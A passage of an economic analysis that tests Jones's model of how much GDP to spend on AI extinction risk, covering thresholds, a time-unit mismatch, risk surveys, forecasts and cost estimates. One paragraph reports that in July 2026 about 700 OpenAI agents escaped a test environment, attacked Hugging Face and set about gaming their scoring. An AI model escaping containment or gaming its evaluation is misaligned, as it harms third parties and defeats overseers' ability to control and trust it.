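The best share averages 8.1 percent across all runs and about 12 percent across those where it is above zero. In the other two exercises, which raise the stakes, fewer runs have a best share of zero. Best shares between zero and 1 percent also become even rarer, occurring in less than 1 percent of runs in each exercise.

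These percentages depend on the ranges as much as on the equations. When the initial risk is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2 percent, only one-twentieth of the runs start with a risk below 0.1 percent. Someone who believes the true risk is probably below 0.1 percent would draw most of their runs from that range, where the best share is usually zero.

For a government that accepts these ranges but is unsure where in them the true values lie, the model's best amount is roughly 10 to 11 percent of GDP rather than 8.1 percent, assuming that the draws are independent. The 8.1 percent figure comes from runs in which the representative person knows the true values and can spend nothing whenever spending is pointless. A real government has to pick one amount before it knows them. The best amount is zero in a third of the runs, so the government's money might turn out to have been wasted, but this doesn't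 mean that it has a one-in-three chance of being right to do nothing now.

Lashkari adds that people may dislike not knowing the odds, on top of disliking the risk itself. In the version he sketches, they would prepare for the worst probabilities they find plausible. If only the size of the risk is in doubt, this increases spending. For example, preparing for a 2 percent risk instead of 1 percent raises the best share from 15.8 to 23.2 percent. But if people also find it plausible that money can't reduce the risk at all, the worst case is a 2 percent risk that spending won't change, so the best choice is to spend nothing.

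### A larger number from a different model

Other set-ups also produce large shares. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, considers a planner who wants the best for everyone and compares two futures. In one, transformative AI brings abundance but might kill everybody. In the other, people give up a fraction of their consumption every year, forever, to make abundance certain. Even with the risk estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which are the lowest among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year.

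This figure is the willingness to pay for complete safety, and it includes no estimate of what safety spending can achieve. So it is more comparable to the $100,000 per person in Jones's opening argument than to his 15.8 percent.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also calculates how much risk the planner would accept in exchange for AI. The planner accepts a one-off chance of extinction when AI takes over only if it is below 0.28 percent. If nearly all of the danger comes fifty years later, because people cannot correct the AI systems they have built, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 percent chance that the systems cannot be corrected. These limits apply to the choice of whether to go ahead with AI at all, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

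### Where spending begins

Setting s = 0 in the equation for the central case gives P = 1, and some spending is worthwhile only if P is above that value. If P is below 1, the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety and each later dollar buys even less, so the best amount to spend is zero.

To find the value of P at which 0.5 percent of GDP is exactly right, set s to 0.005:

P = e^(6.93 × 0.005) / 0.995² ≈ 1.046

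The same calculation for 1 percent of GDP gives about 1.094. The right amount to spend is therefore half a percent of GDP once the first dollar is worth $1.05, and 1 percent once it is worth $1.09. These figures can be converted into levels of risk if the other central values are held fixed. The figures are calculated from the published equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Extinction risk without mitigation | Value of the first dollar (P) | Best share of GDP |
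|---|---|---|
| 0.200% | $0.85 | 0 |
| 0.236% | $1.00 | 0 |
| 0.247% | $1.05 | 0.5% |
| 0.258% | $1.09 | 1.0% |
| 0.300% | $1.27 | 2.7% |
| 0.500% | $2.12 | 8.3% |
| 1.000% | $4.23 | 15.8% |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.236 percent should spend nothing, while someone who puts it at 0.258 percent should spend 1 percent of GDP. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish between those two figures.

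The share climbs this steeply because half a percent of GDP is small compared with the problem as the model describes it. Ten years of spending at that rate removes only about 3.4 percent of the mitigable risk, so the next dollar works almost as well as the first. Consumption has barely fallen, so giving up that dollar is only slightly harder. If the first dollar was clearly worth spending, further spending is still worthwhile at 0.5 percent, and remains so until returns have fallen a good deal or the lost consumption becomes significant. Spending stops this early only if the first dollar was barely worth spending.

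The other assumptions have equally narrow bands. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Spending begins | Best share is 0.5% | Best share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigable share of risk, φ | 50% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 12.9% |
| Effectiveness of spending, ξ | 50% | 15.1% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Value of life | $10 million | $2.36 million | $2.47 million | $2.58 million |

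Jones gives a simpler test for when to spend nothing. The best amount is zero if the product of ξ, T and the willingness to pay to remove the mitigable risk (in years of GDP) is below 1. In the central case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Jones lists three changes that would each bring it below 1: a mitigable share one-fifth as large, spending one-fifth as effective, and an initial risk of 0.1 percent. The exact equation also gives zero spending in all three cases.

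Near the threshold, though, the simple test is too strict. It replaces −ln(1 − ξ) with ξ, which understates the effect of spending when ξ is as large as one half. This puts the threshold for spending at a risk of about 0.33 percent instead of 0.236 percent. Someone who put the risk at 0.3 percent would spend nothing under the simple test, but under the exact equation they would spend 2.7 percent of GDP.

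### What the chart shows

The equation can also be used to reconstruct the edge of the region that Jones marks in his chart with the 0.5 percent cut-off. The initial risk and the mitigable share matter only through their product, so each row below starts from an amount of mitigable risk and gives the effectiveness that spending must reach.

| Mitigable risk | For example | ξ needed for any spending | ξ needed for 0.5% of GDP |
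|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half of a 2% risk | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.5% | Half of a 1% risk | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 0.25% | Half of a 0.5% risk | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| 0.1% | Half of a 0.2% risk | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| 0.05% | Half of a 0.1% risk | 80.6% | 83.7% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so moving the cut-off to zero would hardly change the chart. They differ slightly in the bottom rows, where the risk is small and only very effective spending is worthwhile. When spending is that effective, even half a percent of GDP achieves a noticeable part of what money can do.

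The 0.5 percent threshold is therefore best read as the boundary between spending nothing and spending a lot. A scenario that barely meets it has a best share of 0.5 percent, but the central case also meets it, with a best share of 15.8 percent.

The smaller figure Jones has offered in his talks is close to the same boundary. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones (2026) again said it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, about $100 billion, on safety. If the other central values stay the same, that amount is optimal only if the risk is very close to 0.243 percent. It makes more sense as a minimum, because nearly every set of assumptions in his model that justifies any spending on mitigation justifies more than $100 billion a year.

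## How time units and returns to the first dollars change the answer

Jones's central case counts the cost of mitigation over a ten-year period but seems to count the value of life in single years. If so, correcting this tenfold mismatch lowers the best share of GDP from 15.8 percent to zero. The check below uses the equations and settings of the March 2025 paper, but it does not appear in that paper or in the comments on it by Chevalier and Lashkari. Jones used the same settings in his January 2025 draft and in his slides from July and August, and the abstract of the published chapter gives the same main result.

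### Checking the central case

In the central case, people give up 1.58 years of output over the decade to cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At the model's discounted value of 122 years of consumption per life, this cut in risk is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.4 years. Output equals consumption in the model when nobody spends on mitigation, so people would be giving up almost four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

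The result is similar in dollars. At $85,000 of GDP per person, 1.58 years of output is about $134,000. Divided by the fall in risk, that is about $40 million per expected life saved. Chevalier makes the same kind of calculation for asteroid defence. She divides a generous estimate of total US spending, $3 billion, by the roughly 4,000 American lives it can be expected to save over ten years, and gets about $0.75 million per life. She compares this with the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. By that benchmark, the US spends too little on asteroid defence, while spending 15.8 percent of GDP on AI would cost more than five times the benchmark per expected life saved.

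The rough calculation at the start of Jones's paper supports the same conclusion. In it, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. In the central case, people spend more than that and remove only a third of the risk.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

The model has a single period of T years, and Jones sets income over that period to one. In a footnote, he therefore treats one year's GDP as 1/T, or 0.1 in the central case of ten years. But he gets the value of life, 180, by dividing $10 million by one year's consumption. Dividing by ten years' consumption would give 18 instead, and would lower the adjusted figure from 122 to 12.2.

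Counting both sides in the same units therefore divides P, the value of the safety that the first dollar buys, by T:

e^(αNs) = (P/T) × (1 − s)²

In the central case, the first dollar now buys safety worth $0.42 instead of $4.23. Since later dollars buy even less, the best amount to spend is zero.

In the paper's approximate solution, Jones calculates that removing all of the mitigable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. He subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective, which leaves 40 percent of GDP. But that is a yearly share, so spending over the decade would total four years of GDP, for a benefit worth 0.6 years of GDP. Jones sets the 40 percent aside, saying his approximations break down for such large numbers, although the exact solution has the same units.

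His simple test for when to spend nothing also changes. In consistent units, T drops out of the product, and the central case gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, instead of 3. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore buy a benefit worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP.

### The thresholds in consistent units

With a ten-year period, every threshold for the risk rises tenfold. The table keeps the other central assumptions and solves the equation both ways.

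| Extinction risk without mitigation | Value of the first dollar, consistent units | Best share, paper's units | Best share, consistent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.21 | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | $0.42 | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | $0.85 | 23.2% | 0 |
| 2.5% | $1.06 | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | $1.27 | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | $2.12 | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | $4.23 | 39.5% | 15.8% |

Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent, and 0.5 percent of GDP is optimal at about 2.5 percent. A risk of 5 percent, the survey median that Jones quotes in his August slides, would still justify a very large programme, but his central figure of 1 percent would justify no spending unless spending works better, or more is at stake, than he assumes.

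At a 1 percent risk, making the whole risk mitigable is not enough to justify spending 0.5 percent of GDP, because the first dollar is then worth only $0.85. If half the risk is mitigable, spending a year of GDP has to remove about 84 percent of that half for 0.5 percent to be the best share. Raising the value of a life from $10 million to $24.7 million would also make 0.5 percent the best share.

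Jones's one-at-a-time variations all gave a best share above 5 percent, which made the result look robust. In consistent units, the central case and ten of the eleven variations give zero. Of these, the closest to justifying any spending is the case in which a year of GDP removes 80 percent of the mitigable risk, where the first dollar is worth $0.98. The exception is the case that counts one future generation, which gives a best share of about 4.9 percent, or 2.7 percent if the stakes exactly triple. The paper's main appeal is its claim that large spending makes sense even if future people count for nothing. At a risk of 1 percent, the model supports that claim only in the original units.

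The simulation results change in the same way. Numerical integration over Jones's ranges puts the best amount at zero for about 85 percent of parameter combinations. With the paper's units, the same method gives 33 percent, which matches his published result. If the risk can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, the best amount is zero for about half of the combinations, compared with 12.8 percent in the paper.

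Two other features of the model change the answer in opposite directions. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, at $56,000 per person, but states spending as a share of GDP, which is $85,000 per person. Using GDP for both lowers the value of the first dollar to about $0.28 and raises the risk threshold for the 0.5 percent benchmark to about 3.8 percent.

Fast growth could make some spending worthwhile again. Jones says income in the model can be thought of as growing rapidly because of AI, but his solution holds it at its starting level throughout the period. Suppose instead that income grows by 10 percent a year from the start and a bigger economy can buy proportionally more safety. Giving up a fixed share of income then hurts less each year and pays for more mitigation. The first dollar of spending returns about $1.10 in the central case, or $1.30 if the value of surviving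 into a richer future is included. At 2 percent growth, it returns less than 60 cents. So the case for spending at a 1 percent risk would depend on an economic boom that has already begun.

### A reading that rescues the printed figures

The published numbers are consistent if the 15.8 percent is a one-time total. People would give up 15.8 percent of one year's GDP, or about 1.6 percent a year for ten years, in exchange for safety worth 41 percent of a year's GDP. Jones does call the spending a "one-time investment" in his slides.

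But the arithmetic works for one-time spending only if money reduces risk far more effectively than Jones says. The effectiveness parameter in the central case, 6.93, would apply to one year of GDP instead of ten, so spending a full year's GDP would remove 99.9 percent of the mitigable risk. Jones says it removes 50 percent, and in his August slides a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He also describes the results as yearly spending throughout the paper.

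If the benchmark meant half a percent of one year's US GDP spread over a decade, it would come to about $155 billion in total, or $15.5 billion a year. That is a tenth of what people usually take the figure to mean.

Someone might still believe the 99.9 percent figure, because a year of GDP is an enormous sum and might remove nearly all of whatever risk money can remove. With that figure, the consistent version of the model gives a best share of about 2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones's headline of at least 1 percent could therefore still be right at a 1 percent risk, but that requires a much stronger claim about safety spending than the one in his table of assumptions.

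### What the short calculation still supports

The problem with units does not affect the calculation that spreads $100,000 over the years before the danger arrives. That calculation explicitly divides by ten or twenty years, so its result of 6 to 12 percent of GDP a year correctly estimates what people would pay to remove a 1 percent risk completely. The figure of at least 10 percent in *The Economics of p(doom)* is also unaffected, because it compares a permanent sacrifice of consumption with a permanent benefit.

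In *A.I. & Economic Growth*, his October slides for the Public Affairs Council, Jones (2025) bases his $100 billion proposal on the short calculation. He says the calculation is incomplete because it ignores effectiveness, and refers the audience to the paper for that.

If the $100 billion is a yearly sum, the paper's central assumptions do not justify it. Over ten years it comes to $1 trillion, and that spending has to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even. If spending a year of GDP removes half of a mitigable risk of 0.5 percent, $1 trillion cuts the risk by about 0.011 points, which is too little by a factor of nearly three. That shortfall is small given how little anyone knows about effectiveness, and a person who thinks the first trillion dollars would do three times as much good as Jones assumes can reasonably support the proposal.

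His other shortcut, which gives 1.8 percent, needs correcting because that figure is a share of one year's consumption but has to cover the whole period. Lashkari puts this in dollars. An elasticity of 0.01 times $100,000 is $1,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a year, or about 0.12 percent of GDP per person.

### If the first dollars do the most

All the results so far use Jones's exponential risk function, in which each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk. The first dollar removes more risk than later ones only because more risk remains when it is spent. The function doesn't allow for cheap, obvious measures that would be taken first.

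This is a strong assumption, because a guess about the effect of spending a full year's GDP, some $31 trillion in the United States, also determines the assumed effect of the first billion. Shulman and Thornley assume that spending less than $400 billion on their proposed package of measures would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With Jones's central assumptions, $400 billion cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the package targets a wider range of catastrophes. Still, at a 1 percent risk, the first dollars would need to be only about 2.4 times as productive as Jones assumes for some spending to be worthwhile.

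An alternative is to suppose that the elasticity of risk, η, is constant. Each 1 percent increase in spending then lowers the risk by the same percentage, whether the starting budget is $1 billion or $100 billion. An extra $10 million has the same effect on a $1 billion budget as an extra $1 billion has on a $100 billion budget, so the early dollars do far more. Jones's rearranged formula can be used directly, as long as the value of life is in the same units as the spending:

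s/(1 − s) = η × δ × 122/T

δ is the risk that remains at the chosen level of spending. The 122 falls slightly as people give up consumption, but the change is negligible at shares as small as 1 percent. The table gives the elasticity that makes each budget exactly right over ten years. The last column shows what the elasticity for the 0.5 percent budget would mean in practice.

| Remaining extinction risk | η needed for 0.5% of GDP a year | η needed for 1% of GDP a year | Fall in risk from ten times the spending, at the η for 0.5% |
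|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.83 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 9% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.017 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1% |

If the remaining risk of extinction is 1 percent, 0.5 percent of GDP is the right budget if multiplying safety spending by ten cuts that risk by about a tenth. If the remaining risk is 10 percent, the same increase has to cut it by only about a hundredth. If the remaining risk is 0.1 percent, the increase has to cut it by well over half, which would be hard for any programme to achieve.

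Jones's rough guesses at the elasticity fall on both sides of the 0.04 needed at a 1 percent risk. The 0.01 in his paper would justify only 0.12 percent of GDP a year, or about $38 billion, while the 0.1 in his July slides would justify about 1.2 percent at the same risk. He gives no data for either number. He reports elasticities of around 0.2 from his full model, but these apply at much higher levels of spending. At 0.5 percent of GDP, that model's central assumptions imply an elasticity of only about 0.017, less than half of what is needed.

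With a constant elasticity, the best budget rises roughly in proportion to the remaining risk. If that risk goes up by 9 percent, the best budget also goes up by about 9 percent, say from 0.50 to 0.55 percent of GDP. In the exponential model, raising the risk by about the same proportion, from 2.36 to 2.58 percent, takes the best budget from nothing to 1 percent of GDP. With a constant elasticity, half a percent is the best budget whenever the elasticity multiplied by the remaining risk is about 0.0004, so one person can support it because they think the risk is high and another because they think spending is effective at reducing it.

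The constant elasticity is also an assumption, and it has the opposite bias. It makes the first dollar almost infinitely productive, so the best amount to spend is always above zero unless the elasticity is zero. It also implies that enough money could reduce the risk to almost nothing, whereas Jones allows for some risk that no spending can remove. Neither curve is based on evidence about safety programmes. A government deciding whether to spend its first $10 billion would learn more from estimates of what particular projects can achieve than from a guess about what $31 trillion would do.

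## How large the risk is and how much of it money removes

Under Jones's other central assumptions, half a percent of GDP is the right budget if the extinction risk is about 0.25 percent in his paper's units, or about 2.5 percent in consistent units. Published estimates of the risk range from below the lower figure to above the higher one. Estimates of how much safety spending reduces the risk vary even more and have less evidence behind them.

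### The survey Jones uses

Jones's main evidence that experts take the risk seriously is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones gives the median answer as 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He chose his own central assumption of 1 percent as a conservative figure and did not take it from the survey.

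*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one version of the question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

This risk differs from the one in Jones's model. The question has no deadline and includes futures in which people survive but lose control of their affairs, whereas the risk in the model is that everyone dies at the end of about ten years. A second version of the question set a limit of 100 years. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century is only about 0.5 percent per decade.

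AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, explains its methods in its *FAQ*. It invited everyone it could reach who had published in any of six venues, around 20,000 people, and 15 percent took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The group assigned the three versions of the extinction question at random, and the median answer to each was 5 or 10 percent.

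AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. On the question without a deadline, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

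The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two points. That can happen when many people answer in round numbers, so the doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

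### Forecasters with lower numbers

The 37-fold gap between superforecasters' and AI specialists' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2050 comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which involved more than 200 forecasters over four months. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000, which is much closer to Jones's definition than the survey's definition is. The figures below are from *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*.

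| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates differ 200-fold for 2030 but only 8-fold for 2100, so the groups disagree most about the near term, which is the period that matters in Jones's model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wider class of disasters. In May and June 2026, a panel estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the estimates are 5 and 10 percent.

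Comparing these forecasts with Jones's risk requires guessing what share of such catastrophes would kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists thought a catastrophe of this size was about 4.5 times as likely as extinction by 2050. At that ratio, the new forecasts imply an extinction risk by 2050 of about 0.2 percent with slow progress and 1.1 percent with rapid progress. The superforecasters' ratio was about 24 to 1, which gives about 0.04 and 0.2 percent. Experts now give a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, and the specialists gave the same figure in 2022 without assuming any particular rate of progress. The panels were different, but the comparison shows no sign that expert forecasts of catastrophe have risen sharply.

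Some people inside AI companies give much higher numbers. GZERO Media reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10 percent, an estimate for the same outcome and time frame as Jones's risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. The organisers found their interviewees through their own contacts and concede that the group is unrepresentative.

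### Can a budget rest on these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate the load at which a bridge fails, but there is no record of past extinctions caused by AI and no tested theory that gives the chance of one. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and no one can check whether people who answer "5 percent" are right about one time in twenty.

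In his comments on Jones's paper, Lashkari lists ways sincere survey answers could still mislead. People tend to overstate small probabilities, give too much weight to vivid scenarios, and answer differently depending on how the question is framed. He also quotes two critics of the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer" perspective. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the work part of a well-funded panic campaign.

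Estimates can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly modified version of the same question beforehand. The audience, who had chosen to attend, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean.

AI Impacts has good evidence that this problem is much smaller in its own survey. About 95 percent of those who answered a first question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, so committed activists can't be responsible for that figure.

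But this last result also weakens the survey as evidence about the risk. If people who have at most discussed the subject a few times give the same number as everyone else, the number may reflect little expertise. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The two findings are compatible, since a person can think an outcome 5 percent likely and still worry more about other things, but the second makes the field seem less worried about the danger.

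GZERO Media objects instead that accounts of how AI would end humanity are vague, and that companies preparing to sell shares gain from making their products sound all-powerful. This incentive is a reason to discount what executives say. It is a weaker reason to discount academics' survey answers, and no reason to discount superforecasters' risk estimates, which are low anyway.

The best reply to these doubts is that doing nothing also relies on a guess. A government that spends nothing on AI risk acts as if the danger were very small or spending were useless, whether or not it has put a number on either. AI Impacts makes a version of this argument and adds that its results refute the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. It also calls the forecasts rough estimates that should usually prompt dedicated analysis rather than action on the exact figures.

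That is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but the forecasts are too imprecise to set a national budget. They differ by factors of ten or more, while in Jones's model a change of about a tenth in the risk is enough to move the best budget between nothing and 1 percent of GDP. The forecasts can still support looking hard at particular safety measures, some of which would be worth buying across most of this range.

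### What a dollar of safety buys

Jones cites no measurement of φ, the share of the risk that money can remove, or of ξ, the fraction of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. In his simulations, both range from zero to 100 percent or nearly 100 percent, which suggests that nobody knows either value.

The effect of safety spending on extinction risk cannot be measured directly, because a randomised trial would require several copies of the world with different safety budgets (NunoSempere, 2026, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*). Researchers could study intermediate results, for example by comparing people who narrowly won a research fellowship with people who narrowly missed one, but someone would still have to judge how much each extra researcher lowers the chance of extinction.

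Several writers have estimated the cost of cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. That cut would save 34,000 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $340 billion at $10 million each, or $255 billion at the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. If a programme costs less than this per 0.01 points, the benefit to the United States alone justifies it.

| Estimate | Basis | Cost of a cut of 0.01 points |
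|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, technical safety research | Guess at what the safety community has achieved, set against its cost | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Linch, a forum commenter | Gut feeling about a pool of grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, a research organisation | Illustrative settings in a comparison tool | $130 million to $330 million |
| Shulman and Thornley | Judgement about a package of measures | About $40 billion |
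| Jones, first dollars in the central case | Assumption about spending a year of GDP | About $900 billion |

The last three figures are conversions. Under Rethink Priorities' default settings, $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6 percent reduction in risk. If that means percentage points, the cost per 0.01 points is $130 million to $330 million, not the $1.6 million to $4 million that NunoSempere gives. The figure for Shulman and Thornley comes from dividing the $400 billion cost of their package by its assumed 0.1-point cut in risk. That risk includes catastrophes short of extinction. The figure for Jones is based on annual US GDP of $31 trillion.

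NunoSempere's calculation shows how these numbers are produced. It starts with a community of 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. NunoSempere then assumes that they have lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percent. That last range is effectively a guess at the answer, based on no measurements. The median result is about $27 million per 0.01 points of risk reduction. The mean is about $94 billion, because in a few of the simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing for its money. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, added a note disputing several of the inputs.

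Some other figures that look like costs are estimates of what reducing the risk is worth. NunoSempere lists an Open Philanthropy valuation of $20 billion per 0.01-point cut, and forum answers of $3.5 billion and upwards of $70 billion based on the value of lives saved. NunoSempere compares this to headphones, which might be worth $6,000 to someone who can buy an excellent pair for under $500. Funders may rarely use such numbers. A commenter on *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* had never seen a calculation of this kind behind a grant to reduce existential risk.

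NunoSempere also proposes that funders enthusiastically support any project that reduces existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for about $5.4 million or less. This threshold comes from dividing all the money available to the existential risk community, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, which NunoSempere puts at 7 to 30 percent. It is the most funders could spend per 0.01 points if their money had to remove all the risk, and it isn't evidence that any project can reduce risk at that price. NunoSempere would reject any project that costs more than about $3 billion per 0.01 points. Shulman and Thornley's package costs many times that, though it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at an American value of life.

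Jones's central assumptions imply a cost of reducing risk over 30,000 times NunoSempere's median. Part of the gap comes from scale, since NunoSempere prices the work of a field of at most 10,000 people, while Jones considers a country spending a large part of its output. The low prices can't hold at the larger scale. At $1 billion per 0.01 points, ten years of spending half a percent of GDP would cut the risk by 15 percentage points, which is far more than most forecasters think the total risk is.

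A very low cost per unit of risk is an argument against the 0.5 percent budget. If the risk is 1 percent and each reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs $27 million, society could eliminate the risk for $2.7 billion and then stop spending. Half a percent of GDP, about $155 billion a year, makes sense only if cheap measures run out early and the more expensive ones that follow are still worth buying. The low estimates in the table don't cover those later measures.

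### What recent evidence can add

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a late 2025 study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 types of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They put 18 of the 24 above 10 percent. With cost-effective mitigation, they put only five above 10 percent, but all 24 stayed above 5 percent. The results suggest that the experts expect safety measures to help but a lot of risk to remain. They can't supply a value for φ, because the study counted harms far smaller than extinction as catastrophes, such as a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses.

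Money might also fix some problems that events have exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An outside investigation described by SMARTmania found that about 700 agents had joined in, mainly to work out how the test scored them and to game the scoring. A company can buy better containment, but how much that would lower the chance of extinction is a separate question.

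The same difficulty affects laboratory work on automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do research on making AI behave as its developers intend. Anthropic published a study of them by Chen Yueh-Han and others in August 2026. If such systems fixed ten test failures, that would be useful, and if the work were cheap, it would be a reason to expect more safety research per dollar. But the number of failures fixed has no fixed relation to extinction risk. Connecting the two requires knowing what part of the risk comes from failures of that type, how far the fixes reduce it in more capable systems, and what share of developers adopt them. Any answers would be guesses, but if they were a tenth, a half and a half, the fixes would remove 2.5 percent of the risk.

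Success on today's AI models also may not carry over to more powerful systems. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner distinguish reducing unwanted outputs in current language models from aligning a system that can take over important decisions from people. They argue that developers would have to solve the second problem on the first critical try. If so, a long record of finding and fixing failures is weaker evidence of future safety than it would be in aviation, where engineers learn from crashes.

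### Ways to spend a lot and gain little

Funding can grow faster than the supply of people able to use it. At $150,000 per person, the top of NunoSempere's cost range, $155 billion would pay for about a million safety researchers a year, or a hundred times the highest estimate of the field's size used in the same calculation. Much of the money could go to computing power instead, but people would still have to decide which experiments to run. A programme that started at full size would probably spend its first years raising salaries and hiring people with little relevant training. In Jones's model, by contrast, a dollar buys as much safety in the first year as in the tenth.

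Spending can also increase the risk. NunoSempere is unsure whether the AI safety community has done more good than harm, because warnings about powerful AI may have attracted people who wanted to build it. People from the rationality community, a network with a long-standing interest in AI risk, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Technical safety work carries a similar danger, because a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more profitable to develop further.

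Jones's risk function assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, so it leaves out the possibility that spending could raise it. Suppose a programme has an 80 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20 percent chance of raising it by 0.2 points. The expected reduction is 0.04 points, which is slightly too little to justify spending 0.5 percent of GDP for ten years. Without the chance of harm, the programme would easily justify that spending. NunoSempere suggests favouring work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. That would limit what a very large budget could fund.

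Some of the risk may depend more on rules than on research. Jones takes AI development as given, but Lashkari questions whether safety spending can be separated from it, because most of the mitigation measures in a prominent 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect AI development. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 four percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. A world with slow progress would differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of slowing down. But it is about a hundred times the reduction in extinction risk that the 0.5 percent programme needs to break even, so slowing down could matter a great deal even if the pace of development accounts for only a small part of the gap.

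Output lost to a slowdown counts as mitigation spending, but a finance ministry could not bring about a slowdown by creating a research fund. Companies or governments would have to decide on one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and President Trump immediately rejected the idea. Jones ended his August 2025 talk with related questions, including how to deal with competition between developers and whether to tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

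### Which beliefs clear the 0.5 percent condition

The table compares each group's number with the two risk thresholds, keeping Jones's central assumptions about effectiveness. Because those thresholds apply to a ten-year period, the third column spreads longer forecasts evenly over time. It also spreads the survey answers over a century, although the main question had no deadline, and it treats them as if they referred to extinction alone.

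| Belief | Risk as stated | Risk per decade | Above 0.25% (paper's units)? | Above 2.5% (consistent units)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | No | No |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.05% | No | No |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress, converted, by 2050 | 0.2% | 0.1% | No | No |
| 2026 expert panel, rapid progress, converted, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.45% | Yes | No |
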